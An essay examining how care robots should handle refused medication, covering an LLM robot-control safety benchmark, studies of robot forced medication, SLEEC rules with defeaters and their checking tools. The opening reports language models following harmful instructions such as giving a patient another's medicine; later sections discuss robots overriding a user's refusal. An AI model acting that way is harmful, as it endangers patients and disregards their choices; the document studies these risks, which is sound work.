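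Nakao and Takemoto (2026) ran the closest test of robot control in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated robot in a patient room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, and could refuse or choose from 11 robot skills, such as picking up an object. The instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving patient A the medicine labelled for patient B. Another model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

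On average, the models broke them in 54.4 per cent of cases. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Extra medical training did not significantly improve safety overall, and a prompt designed to make the least safe models more careful helped only modestly.

Nakao and Takemoto got these figures with the models' extended reasoning switched off wherever possible. Their newest models date from April 2026, and among open-weight models later releases tended to be safer, so current ones may do better. The models also read a description of the room instead of seeing it, so the test leaves out the problem of the turned head.

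More importantly, most of these instructions don't pose dilemmas. A robot needs only a simple rule to refuse to give one patient another's medicine, so the failures are in rule-level work, which the argument assumes machines can already do. A language model may discuss a dying patient's values thoughtfully and still hand over the wrong tablets, even though Rasmussen's levels suggest that a machine will master rules before it can reason about goals.

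So the general premise that robots cannot do knowledge-level work is too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody has yet shown that a robot can do this work dependably enough to be trusted to decide when to refuse.

### Competence and authority

A robot that judged refusals as well as an excellent nurse might still lack the authority to overrule the user. Competence is how well someone judges, and authority is whether they are entitled to decide. People often have one without the other. A doctor can usually predict the effects of missed insulin better than her patient can, but a patient who understands the risk can generally still refuse the insulin.

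Townsend and colleagues present both ideas without separating them. They write that robots *cannot* do knowledge-level work, which is a claim about competence. But when they discuss cars, they attribute the lack of such automation largely to ethical, moral and legal issues that require input from users and other stakeholders. That is mostly a point about authority, and it would still apply to a car with perfect judgement.

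The argument can rest on either competence or authority. If people should settle value conflicts because they are better at it, the argument gets weaker as machines improve. It also supports leaving the decision to experts, which may be why Townsend and colleagues look to trained medical professionals and carers for this kind of reasoning. If the decision instead belongs to certain people however well a machine might make it, the argument doesn't depend on what robots cannot do. But it doesn't support handing the decision to stakeholders in general, because the person with the strongest claim to decide about an injection is the one receiving it.

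A defender of robot decision-making could reply that people can delegate authority. A user might tell the robot in the morning, "If I refuse my insulin when I'm low and irritable, keep asking." The robot's competence matters again here, because it would be foolish to delegate to a poor judge. Even so, the robot's permission comes from her, and she could presumably withdraw it. If she then refuses while irritable, it is unclear whether she has withdrawn it, and the instruction was meant to avoid that kind of question.

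People also connect authority to things that have nothing to do with judgement. In an informal poll with 325 responses, the robotics site Robohub asked whether a care robot should obey Jack, a stroke patient whose doctor has advised a healthy diet, when he orders junk food. Who owned the robot played a significant role in people's attitudes, although ownership doesn't affect how well the robot can judge diets.

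### Forced medication by a robot and by a nurse

The most direct evidence on how people see a robot that carries out someone else's decision comes from Finland. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four main experiments that used variations of one short story. In the story, set in 2035, a patient refuses medication. The supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse, either a human called Lena or a robot called Lena-Med, has information suggesting that the drug isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse then either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

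Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The table shows how much lower the robot scored than the human when both used force.

| Participants analysed | What else varied | Robot's score for using force, compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 lower |
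| 981 people online | Nurse described as competent or incompetent | 0.58 lower if competent, 0.68 lower if incompetent |
| 267 library visitors | Patient unharmed or dead the next day | 0.56 lower if unharmed, 0.70 lower if dead |
| 500 people online | Supervising doctor human or AI | Lower, in the same pattern |

When the nurse respected the refusal, people did not consistently judge a robot nurse less favorably than a human one. They objected to a robot using force on someone who had said no.

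This is awkward for the five-premise argument, which recommends this division, with a doctor settling the conflict and a robot carrying out the result. Of all the combinations Laakasuo and colleagues tried, the obedient robot consistently did worst. Describing the robot as competent didn't close the gap, which suggests that participants cared about more than skill. But the description praised only its general work, so they may still have doubted its ethical judgement.

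The story isn't a fair test of the insulin case. The drug wasn't strictly necessary, and respecting the patient always meant disobeying the doctor, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people approved of the respect or the disobedience. Physical force is also an extreme case. Laakasuo and colleagues cite Vanderelst and Willems's earlier finding that ratings of a care robot depended on whether it repeated its request or used force, and on how serious the patient's condition was. A robot that only keeps asking might get a much milder reaction.

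Before the experiments, the researchers read the robot version to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most were frightened or repelled, mainly because the patient had lost control, and many forgot that the story had a robot in it. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others pointed out that you can ask a human nurse for her reasons. One 73-year-old woman added that the nurse could go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant.

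Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) later ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants, reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. They found that people approved less of an AI doctor than of a human one for withdrawing life support. The gap remained even when the AI only recommended the withdrawal, so leaving the last step to a human may reassure people less than designers hope. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support going, and also for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection at the patient's request. The result for active euthanasia fits the idea that authority comes from the patient. But doubts about the AI's competence accounted for part of the gap, as did its limited ability to explain itself, so the public doesn't fully separate competence from authority.

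These ratings show that a doctor's order doesn't make a robot's action acceptable to the people it might be done to. They can't establish who is entitled to decide, since a majority may be wrong about that.

### Dividing work by the point of the activity

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) classify activities by their purpose, whereas the ladder classifies steps by the kind of thinking they require. An activity is goal-directed if its main purpose is a result outside the activity itself, as with driving to work. It is practice-oriented if the purpose lies largely in doing it, as with having a drink with friends. They argue that robots may take over the goal-directed parts of care, but that people should arguably keep certain practice-oriented ones.

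Their example of a separable activity is collecting urine samples from children having chemotherapy. The sample is needed for a test, but collecting it can expose the nurse to toxic drugs. In their design, a hypothetical robot travels to the patient's room, checks that a nurse is present, fetches the sample from the toilet and reports to the nurse, who decides what happens next. The nurse avoids exposure to the drugs but stays in contact with the child and remains responsible for the result.

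Lifting someone out of bed is harder to divide. A robot might be better than a tired carer at just moving the patient at a safe angle, speed and force. But a carer who lifts a patient also makes eye contact, notices signs of illness and builds the trust that may later lead the patient to take her medicine or be honest about her symptoms. If a robot takes over the lift, the carer loses that chance to do these things.

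The ladder would not account for this. Lifting is mostly skill-level work with no obvious value conflict, so under the five-premise argument the robot would do it. The same goes for handing out tablets. If the carer who brings them is the user's only visitor that day, replacing the carer with a perfectly accurate dispenser could still leave the user worse off.

Most care has both kinds of purpose, and people disagree about which matters more. One person may see being lifted as a way to get to the bathroom and prefer not to have company, while another values the human contact. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think both views are legitimate, and that older people should therefore generally choose for themselves, at least at home. They accept stricter limits in nursing homes, where staff have to look after many residents under shared rules. They also insist that the choice be real, because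 if robots are cheaper, institutions may stop offering human help to people who prefer it.

Their approach is a useful check on the ladder, particularly for tasks that look purely mechanical. It helps less with the refused insulin, because they treat the tension between a patient's autonomy and her life or health as an old problem of medical ethics that exists with or without robots, and they decline to take a position on it. When people disagree about the point of an activity, the approach again depends on who has the authority to choose.

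### Knowing the norms and carrying out the order

The premise that stakeholders know the relevant norms better than the robot may hold for some norms and not others. A language model may have absorbed more professional codes than any family has read, but the daughter knows that her mother hates being fussed over in front of visitors. Stakeholders also differ in their values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians had distinct value priorities too. Townsend and colleagues claim only that the stakeholders' choice records what people would choose, not that it is correct. The robot then needs a reason to follow these people's preferences rather than someone else's, and better knowledge of norms doesn't supply one.

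Carrying out a person's decision can itself require judgement. An order to give the medicine, for example, leaves open how far the robot may go in overriding the user. The Finnish story raises a worse problem, because the nurse has information that counts against the doctor's order. A robot that made no judgements of its own would use force despite that information. If it instead weighed the information and held back, it would be reasoning from the purpose of the order, which robots supposedly cannot do.

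Stakeholders can try to avoid this by listing in advance the cases where the robot should depart from its default, but the list will cover only the cases they think of.

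## Writing value priorities as rules with exceptions

Researchers usually write such a list for a robot as SLEEC rules. A SLEEC rule states a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirement in the form "when this, then that, unless". The "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels or replaces the default response in stated circumstances. The rules put the choices that stakeholders made on the decision ladder into a form that software can follow.

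### From a principle to a first rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain how to write these rules, using as an example a robot that helps a person dress at home. They start with principles such as privacy, avoiding harm and respect for self-determination. These are too general for a robot to act on, so they look for more concrete proxies for each principle. Their proxies for self-determination are the user's assent and instructions. For privacy, they distinguish being seen undressed from having personal data shared.

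Roboticists then list the robot's capabilities, which here are recognising speech, talking, opening and closing the curtains, and calling a support team by voice or video. Stakeholders ask how each capability could serve or damage each proxy. Speech recognition supports self-determination because it lets the robot hear instructions. A video call could expose a half-dressed user, so the robot can also make calls by voice alone. Wherever a capability affects a proxy, the stakeholders can write a simple rule, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them".

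Next, the stakeholders look for situations in which the simple rule would do harm. Opening the curtains while the user is undressed compromises her privacy, so they add a defeater under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. They then check the longer rule for new problems. A refusal could upset her badly, so they add another defeater under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. They repeat this until nobody can find another change worth making.

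The finished rule is easy to read, but it isn't obviously right. It protects the user's own privacy, which she could normally give up by asking for the curtains to be opened. Under this rule, the robot refuses a calm request and explains why, but opens the curtains if the user becomes distressed. Townsend and colleagues note that the first defeater somewhat reduces the user's self-determination. They deliberately avoid a fixed ranking of principles and leave the trade-off to stakeholders' judgement of what matters most in the situation.

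Calinescu and colleagues make this method part of a longer process with five stages:

1. Developers specify what the robot can sense and do.
2. Stakeholders write the rules.
3. Analysts check the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot, both in its training data and as limits on its behaviour during use.
5. Engineers verify that the robot's design obeys the rules.

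A problem at any stage can send people back to an earlier one. If stakeholders cannot agree, or the robot would need a capability that nobody can build or afford, the process may end with the robot being cancelled. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it prevents the use of a robot that could violate people's norms.

The method calls for a wide range of stakeholders, including users, carers, lawyers and ethicists. A narrower group wrote the rules for ALMI, the home robot that helps with cooking. Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four rule writers, with expertise in computer science, engineering, moral psychology and law. Potential users and their carers had helped choose the robot's tasks, but the list includes neither group.

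### The form of a rule, and which defeater wins

A rule in the SLEEC language links a triggering event, such as a timer going off or a user falling, to a response, which is another event and often has a time limit. The rule can also refer to measures, which are facts the robot checks as needed, such as whether the user is busy. For example, one of the ALMI rules has the robot announce a meal within ten minutes of the scheduled time unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds her later. A rule can also include an "otherwise" clause, which specifies what the robot should do if the response doesn't happen in time.

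A programmer could replace many defeaters with an extra condition at the start of the rule, as in "if A and not C, then B". Townsend and colleagues kept the "unless" form on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. This form is also easier to read when a rule has several defeaters.

When a rule has several defeaters, someone has to specify which one takes precedence if more than one applies. In the version Calinescu and colleagues describe, the robot follows the last defeater in the rule whose condition is true. If that defeater has no response of its own, the rule doesn't apply at all. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023), a second defeater likewise overrides both the default and the first defeater. The order of the clauses therefore works as a ranking of values.

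*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which a defeater counts only if all the earlier ones are also true. The difference matters for one of the paper's rules, which is for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient isn't ready at mealtime, the robot reminds her to eat. The rule has three defeaters, in this order: she is asleep, she is in REM sleep, and she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). The table compares what the robot does for a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia.

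| The patient at risk is | If the last true defeater wins | If all earlier defeaters must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Alert the nurse | Remind her to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Alert the nurse | Wake her gently, and alert the nurse if that fails within five minutes |
| In REM sleep | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |

Under the stricter version, this rule makes the robot alert the nurse straight away only if the patient is in REM sleep. Another rule tells the robot to suspend a training session and alert the nurse if exercise has caused the patient a physical problem. Here too, the defeater takes effect only if she has done too few repetitions and the robot has already encouraged her. The researchers chose that order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary program to deal with severe problems. But if a patient hurt herself while completing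 every repetition, the robot would follow this rule and show her the next exercise.

The two versions are easy to confuse. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* that the active clause is the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires every earlier condition to hold. Stakeholders who approve a rule in plain English therefore need to know which version the robot will use.

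### The four medicine rules, in words and in code

Townsend and colleagues write their four responses to refused medicine as rules in English, then combine these into two rules in the SLEEC language. The table paraphrases both SLEEC rules.

| Rule | In words | In code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical medicine, high urgency: give it and call support immediately | Critical medicine: give it and call support within 1 minute |
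| 2 | Critical medicine, moderate or low urgency: hold off for 2 hours, then give it and call support | Unless urgency is below medium: then give it and call support within 2 hours |
| 3 | Non-critical medicine: do not give it, and count consecutive refusals | Non-critical medicine: add one to the count |
| 4 | Non-critical medicine, count at 10: call support and reset the count | Unless the count is 10 or more: then call support and reset the count |

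The two versions of Rule 2 differ in timing. A robot following the wording leaves the user alone for two hours, but one following the code may give her the medicine at any time before then, even a minute after she refuses it, so she has no guaranteed time to change her mind. The code is closer to Townsend and colleagues' description elsewhere of a medicine that the user needs within two hours. For such a medicine, the wording is also dangerous, because the robot would do nothing until the deadline.

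The urgency levels don't match either. The wording gives the user extra time at moderate or low urgency, but "below medium" in the code means only low. At medium urgency the defeater fails and the default applies, so if a user refused an antibiotic of medium urgency, the robot would try to give it to her and call support within a minute. Changing "below medium" to "below high" would correct this.

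The difference in Rule 3 is the most serious for self-determination. The written rule forbids the robot to give a non-critical medicine that the user has refused, but the code only requires it to count the refusal. If another part of its program tells it to complete every dose on the schedule, the robot can count her refusal, give her the vitamin tablet anyway and still comply with the code. A proper translation would need a separate rule forbidding the robot to give the refused medicine.

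The refusal count causes two smaller problems. The rule's wording refers to consecutive refusals, but the code resets the count only when the robot calls support. Unless some other software also resets it when the user accepts a dose, someone who skips her vitamin once a month will eventually be reported as though she had refused it many times in a row. If the count starts at zero, the report will also come one refusal late, because the tenth refusal raises the count to ten and the robot calls support only at the eleventh.

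The support team's role is also unclear. Under the rule, the robot calls or advises the team, but when Townsend and colleagues introduce the rule, they write that the team needs to give the medicine. The user could therefore get either a phone call about her vitamins or a visit from someone who has come to make her take them.

The code is an illustration for a hypothetical robot, and each of these slips would be easy to correct. But the set of rules is very small, and Sinem Getir Yaman, who helped write it, also led the work on the 2023 version of the language. A real robot might need hundreds of rules. Stakeholders who agreed to the English wording would have no reason to suspect that the robot was following different rules.

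### A fall and a smoke alarm

Rules can also conflict when more than one applies. Under the ALMI rules, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes if the smoke alarm sounds. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the two can conflict. If the user falls and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall. The fall rule forbids a call until the fourth minute, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

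To find out when this happens, let *s* be the number of minutes between the fall and the alarm, *d* the time allowed for the fire call, and *b* the length of the block on calls. The fire call is due at *s* + *d*, and the block ends at *b*. The robot cannot obey both rules if the call is due before the block ends:

*s* + *d* < *b*

With *d* = 2 and *b* = 4, this means any alarm that sounds less than two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the call is due by minute five, so the robot can wait until the block ends at minute four and then call. Waiting obeys both rules but leaves the user in a burning kitchen for an extra minute.

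Calinescu and colleagues give the block as four minutes in the rule but three minutes in their explanation. With a three-minute block, the robot faces a conflict only if the alarm sounds less than one minute after the fall. An alarm two minutes after the fall would still leave time for a call between the third and fourth minutes. Their explanation describes a conflict for any alarm within three minutes, which is too broad under either figure.

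They fix this by shortening the block to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the block has then always ended by the time the fire call is due. If the alarm sounds first, the robot can avoid the problem by calling at once. But if it delays and the user falls more than a minute after the alarm, the block can still cover all the time the robot has left to call.

The repair also affects falls where there is no fire. The original rule protected the user's refusal for four minutes, and the new one protects it for only one. After that, the new rule neither requires nor forbids a call. Some users might welcome this, since neither version has a clause for someone who says no and then changes her mind. But this is a decision about how long a refusal should count, made to solve a problem with smoke alarms.

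A more direct repair would be to add another defeater that lifts the block on calls if the smoke alarm has sounded. The user's refusal would still block calls for the full four minutes after an ordinary fall, but the robot could call immediately in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues come close to this when they describe how engineers would build the rules into the robot. They let the smoke alarm take priority over the block there, but their revised rule doesn't include that exception.

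The fall rule's proxy causes another fault. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the original rule treats her silence as a refusal and forbids the robot to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues correct this by applying the block only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot would ask "Are you okay?" and use its sensors to check for a reaction. This works for an unconscious user, but a user who has had a stroke might look at the robot and be unable to answer. She would count as responsive and not assenting, so the rule would still forbid the robot to call for help during the first minute. A rule that blocked the call only if she had *refused* would handle her case better.

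### What the checking tools can find

Nobody can reliably find such faults by reading a long list of rules, so researchers have built software to look for them. The two main tools are SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC. The table shows the faults they check for.

| Fault | Meaning | Example | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot cannot always obey both rules | The fall and the smoke alarm | Both tools |
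| Redundancy | One rule adds nothing to another | "Finish dressing the user" beside "finish dressing the user within two minutes" | Both tools |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that stakeholders want to prevent | Giving a vitamin tablet the user has refused | LEGOS-SLEEC |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules forbid something the robot is there to do | Calling for help when the user is unconscious | LEGOS-SLEEC |

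SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a mathematical description of which events may happen and when, with time measured in clock ticks. It then searches for a sequence of events that leaves the robot with no permitted next step. Getir Yaman and colleagues demonstrate this with two rules about curtains, using an earlier tool called SLEECVAL. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and the other forbids opening them if the user is undressed. Three one-second ticks after an undressed user makes the request, the robot can neither wait another tick nor open the curtains without breaking a rule, so the tool reports a conflict and prints the sequence that led to it.

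SLEECVAL found four conflicting pairs and two redundant pairs in the first version of a nine-rule set for a dressing robot. The checks took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. The tool compares rules in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rules. Still, Getir Yaman and colleagues estimate that checking 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes.

Checking rules two at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose the robot must tell the user's daughter about a fall within five minutes or, failing that, tell the nurse. A second rule forbids calling the daughter at night, and a third forbids calling the nurse during her break. If the user falls at night during the nurse's break, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

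LEGOS-SLEEC avoids this limit by translating all the rules into logic and checking them together. If it finds a fault, it produces a proof and translates the relevant parts back into the rule language so that non-programmers can follow it. This matters because eight people who tried SLEECVAL, including lawyers and philosophers, found it easy to use but wanted clearer explanations of the faults. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports that researchers had used the tool's components in nine case studies, and that four people from different disciplines helped test a new interface.

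Checking the rules can also lead people to add new capabilities. According to the Normative Requirements Repository, after analysing the ALMI rules, the stakeholders resolved one conflict by adding an event for asking about a call for help.

LEGOS-SLEEC can detect insufficient or overly restrictive rules only if people list what the robot must never do and what it must always be able to do. It could detect the gap in Rule 3 of the medicine case only if someone had listed giving a refused vitamin as a concern. Both tools could miss the wrong urgency level in Rule 2, because "below medium" is a consistent condition even though it isn't the one stakeholders chose. Someone still has to compare the code with the wording, or try the code on examples and ask stakeholders whether they agree with the results.

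SLEEC-TK can also check a model of the robot against its rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot is designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes, when the rule allows four. The tool finds this sequence before anyone builds the robot. However, the check covers only what is in the model, so a robot that fails to recognise a fallen user could still pass if the model assumes it will. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) guides engineers through the whole method, from writing the rules to checking a design, again using a dressing robot as the example.

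### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes SLEEC@run.time, which adds a separate layer of software that applies the rules while the robot is in use. This layer converts the robot's sensor readings into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising". It then works out which response the rules require and sends it to the robot, overriding any planned tasks. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the program, people can change them without rewriting the robot's software.

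The researchers wrote nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, covering training sessions, meals, requests for data and requests for snacks. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she can't eat yet, unless her blood sugar is low. In that case, it gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. The researchers record that the default response supports her diet but takes away some of her dignity and self-determination.

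They then interviewed four academics, one at a time, and revised the rules as they went. The academics found the rules generally clear and correct but suggested several changes. One change concerned a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. In the revised rules, the robot asks her permission to keep the door open. If she refuses, it closes the door and alerts the nurse, and the training session doesn't start.

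The academics disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data if she hasn't agreed to share it. Two thought that withholding it protected her self-determination, while another considered it simply a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the legal explanation. All four academics had published research on SLEEC rules and worked in fields related to computer science. Their approval suggests that the rules are well written, but patients and nurses might have objected to other things, such as a robot refusing them a snack.

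The researchers tested the software on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, working out the correct response to each from the rules. The software chose the correct response every time, which shows that it applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are good. The expected answers came from the same strict reading of defeaters, so a robot that only reminded an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat would have passed.

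The extra software added an average of 76.1 milliseconds to the robot's response, and never more than 104. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses in much larger sets of rules, but it stayed small for sets the size of published examples. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when the response is to alert a nurse. But the robot was given the conditions in the test, so it did not have to do the harder task of recognising that a patient is distressed or in pain.

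The researchers also tried the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue, as the rule required. This version did not yet support time limits, so it could not apply the rule's one-minute rest or alert the nurse if a sleeping patient failed to wake within five minutes. The test shows that the software can control a real robot, but not that it can enforce all the rules during a patient's day.

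### Can a list of exceptions ever be complete?

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that nobody could produce a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. This is a serious objection to SLEEC rules, because a robot in a situation its rules don't anticipate still follows the default, or whichever defeater happens to fit. The software in SLEEC@run.time can't detect such gaps, because it assumes the rules are complete and treats a situation as ethically acceptable when no rule applies.

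Townsend and colleagues accept in their 2022 and 2025 papers that they cannot guarantee they have found every defeater. Their main reply is that the method lets people add new ones as they discover them. They also argue that a rule listing every possible exception would be useless even if someone could write it, because it would be too long for anyone to learn or apply, a point they take from the philosopher John Horty. People manage with short principles that they refine as new cases arise, and a robot's rules could develop in the same way.

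This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rules must be perfect before they are worth writing, but it is less help to the first user who encounters a missing exception. Suppose her daughter has already given her the insulin and the robot is about to give her a second dose. Stakeholders can add an exception for earlier doses the following week, but that will be too late to prevent this one. Adding exceptions also depends on someone noticing that the robot did the wrong thing. People would probably notice a harmful overdose, but they might not notice that a user had quietly given up asking for her curtains to be opened.

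The developers also need to know when to stop looking and put the robot into use. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed continuing until further work no longer increases people's confidence in the rules. They compare this to the philosopher Richard Holton's "That's it!" clause, which ends a piece of moral reasoning by stating that nothing else is relevant. But confidence can level off either because the rules are good or because the people involved have run out of ideas, which might happen quickly with four specialists from similar backgrounds. Calinescu and colleagues still list formal criteria for stopping among unsolved problems. They also want robots that can adapt their rules to particular users during use, which would help with some gaps but make it harder to keep the guarantees obtained by checking the rules beforehand.

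Since some gaps will remain, stakeholders should choose each default partly for how it will work in cases they haven't thought of. Rule 1 in the medicine case covers both insulin and asthma inhalers, and its default is to give the medicine within a minute. This is sensible for an inhaler, because a delay could kill the user and an unnecessary puff usually does little harm. But a second dose of insulin can be dangerous, and there is often time to ask someone first. A safer default for insulin would be to call a carer or nurse and give the dose only after one of them has checked why the user refused it.

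## Whose judgement counts when stakeholders disagree

Suppose the robot calls a nurse about the refused insulin, and the nurse finds nothing that the rules failed to cover, such as a dose already given. The user knows what insulin does and what may happen without it, but she is tired of injections and doesn't want this one. The nurse and the user's daughter think she should have it. Leaving the decision to "the stakeholders" doesn't settle it, because they disagree.

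### Four kinds of say

A person can have a say in a decision in at least four ways:

- If she is consulted, whoever decides must consider her view but can still go against it.
- If she has a vote, her view counts for a fixed share of the result, and she can lose.
- If she has a veto, she can block an option but can't choose what happens instead.
- If she decides, her choice settles the matter, perhaps within limits that other people set.

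The same person can have a different kind of say on each question. For example, the user might decide whom the robot calls and be able to veto injections, while the doctor decides how long a dose can safely wait.

A vote may look like the fairest way to settle a disagreement, but it suits this one badly. The user loses whenever her doctor and daughter agree, even though the injection goes into her arm. A vote can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose the three of them rank the robot's options like this:

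| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Leave her alone | Call the nurse | Keep asking |
| Daughter | Keep asking | Leave her alone | Call the nurse |
| Doctor | Call the nurse | Keep asking | Leave her alone |

Two of the three would rather the robot kept asking than left her alone. Two would rather it left her alone than called the nurse, and two would rather it called the nurse than kept asking. Every option therefore loses to another, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore makes the choice, and for a robot that could be the developer.

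Vetoes have a different weakness. If the user can block the injection and the doctor can block leaving her alone, the robot needs a third option that neither has ruled out. In practice, this is often a call to another person.

### A rule written without the user

Townsend and colleagues' list of stakeholders for the medicine case leaves out the user. This may be an oversight, but a developer who followed the list would give her none of the four kinds of say. Her "no" would trigger a rule, much as the smoke alarm does. The robot would still leave her alone when she refused a vitamin, but only because other people had chosen that rule, and they could change it without asking her.

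The doctors, nurses and carers on the list are also all responsible for her health and may be blamed if she falls ill, but none of them has to have the injection. A group like this could easily agree to put preventing harm first without noticing that it had heard only one side.

Developers cannot consult every future user at design time, but they can involve other people with diabetes at that stage and the particular user at set-up. The other patients' participation doesn't replace hers, because what they would accept is evidence of what she might want, but it doesn't give anyone her permission.

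### Older people and their carers on the same disputes

The largest study of how users and carers would settle such conflicts comes from ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a home robot for older people. Its ethicists, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, first proposed six values for such robots: autonomy (self-determination), safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They argued that autonomy should take priority when these values conflict. In their view, the technology should help older people keep as much control over their lives as younger adults have, including the freedom to ignore medical advice.

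Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, then compared this ranking with the views of 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, informal carers such as relatives, or paid carers. The groups discussed four stories about people living with a robot. In one, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's prompts to walk and tells her nurse that she is moving more. In another, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help. He once lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, but he still won't let the robot alert his family when he falls.

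All three kinds of group looked for a compromise first. If that failed, the older people tended to think the user's wishes should win, and the informal carers accepted that they might have to give in. The paid carers were less willing to concede. One would have told Louis to accept the alerts, or "we can't support you staying at home any more".

Falls were the main exception to the user's priority. In every group, most people felt that the robot should call for help if Louis could not get up, whatever he had said. He could choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited (one paid carer suggested a call after ten minutes in the same spot), but he could not switch the alert off. The ALMI fall rule, by contrast, never requires a call that the user has refused.

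Draper and Sorell extend the groups' view of falls to medicine, suggesting that the robot could raise an alarm when missed doses become dangerous. But an alarm only brings a person to the user, whereas an injection puts a drug into her body. The participants welcomed reminders about medicine but disliked the idea of a robot forcing anyone to do anything. Some worried that even persistent prompting could wear a user down until she complied. The study therefore supports having the robot call someone when a user refuses insulin, but not having it inject her.

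It also counts against the rule that a user is reported after refusing ten vitamins. Draper and Sorell think that health professionals should not use the robot's records to check whether a patient is telling the truth about her treatment, unless she consents. Missing ten vitamins is hardly dangerous enough to justify an exception.

The agreement between the groups and the ethicists' ranking is less striking than it looks, because Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between their own six values and then searched the transcripts for those values. The study was also qualitative, so it can't show what proportion of older people would agree. The robot was meant for people who live alone and can still think clearly, so the study leaves out many of the hardest cases.

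Some participants settled the disputes by assuming that the user had accepted conditions before the robot arrived. Draper and Sorell develop this into a procedure. The provider explains what the robot can do, asks the user which functions she would find useful, and tells her how she can refuse to cooperate with those functions. She might try living with the robot and then without it. If she later repeatedly ignores the agreement, the provider discusses the record with her and may take the robot away.

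How much such an agreement should count depends on the alternatives she had when she made it. One older participant thought Marie should pay some attention to the robot, but said she was assuming that nobody had told Marie to choose between the robot and a care home. An informal carer in another group wanted users to sign a statement accepting the robot instead of a care home. A user who signs such a statement has agreed to accept the robot, but it would be a stretch to treat every later instruction from it as her own wish.

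### Do carers' own interests count?

Louis's falls also affect his daughters-in-law, who bring him food, clean his home and do his laundry, and who took turns looking after him during his infection. Jenkins and Draper (2015) used the same focus groups in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* to examine conflicts between users' and carers' interests. Some participants thought that the family's work entitled them to something in return, such as the fall alerts. Jenkins and Draper agree that carers' interests matter, and argue that a fairly trivial interest of the user's, such as gambling online for fun, should give way to a carer's interest in not inheriting debts.

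Louis plays poker through the robot and often loses, and his daughters-in-law want to block the site. The groups disagreed about the family's motives. Some paid carers suspected that such relatives were protecting their inheritance. Older people were more willing to see the family's concern as legitimate, because the children would have to deal with the consequences.

Participants also had firm views about which relatives should speak up. Many wanted Louis's sons to talk to him, although his daughters-in-law do the caring in the story. Some cited the blood relationship. Others thought that Louis would listen to his sons more, or that a man should help him if he fell in the shower. Participants mostly felt that the daughters-in-law should have asked a doctor or nurse before taking away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. They gave authority to blood relatives and medical professionals,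 and rather little to the daughters-in-law, who probably knew his habits best.

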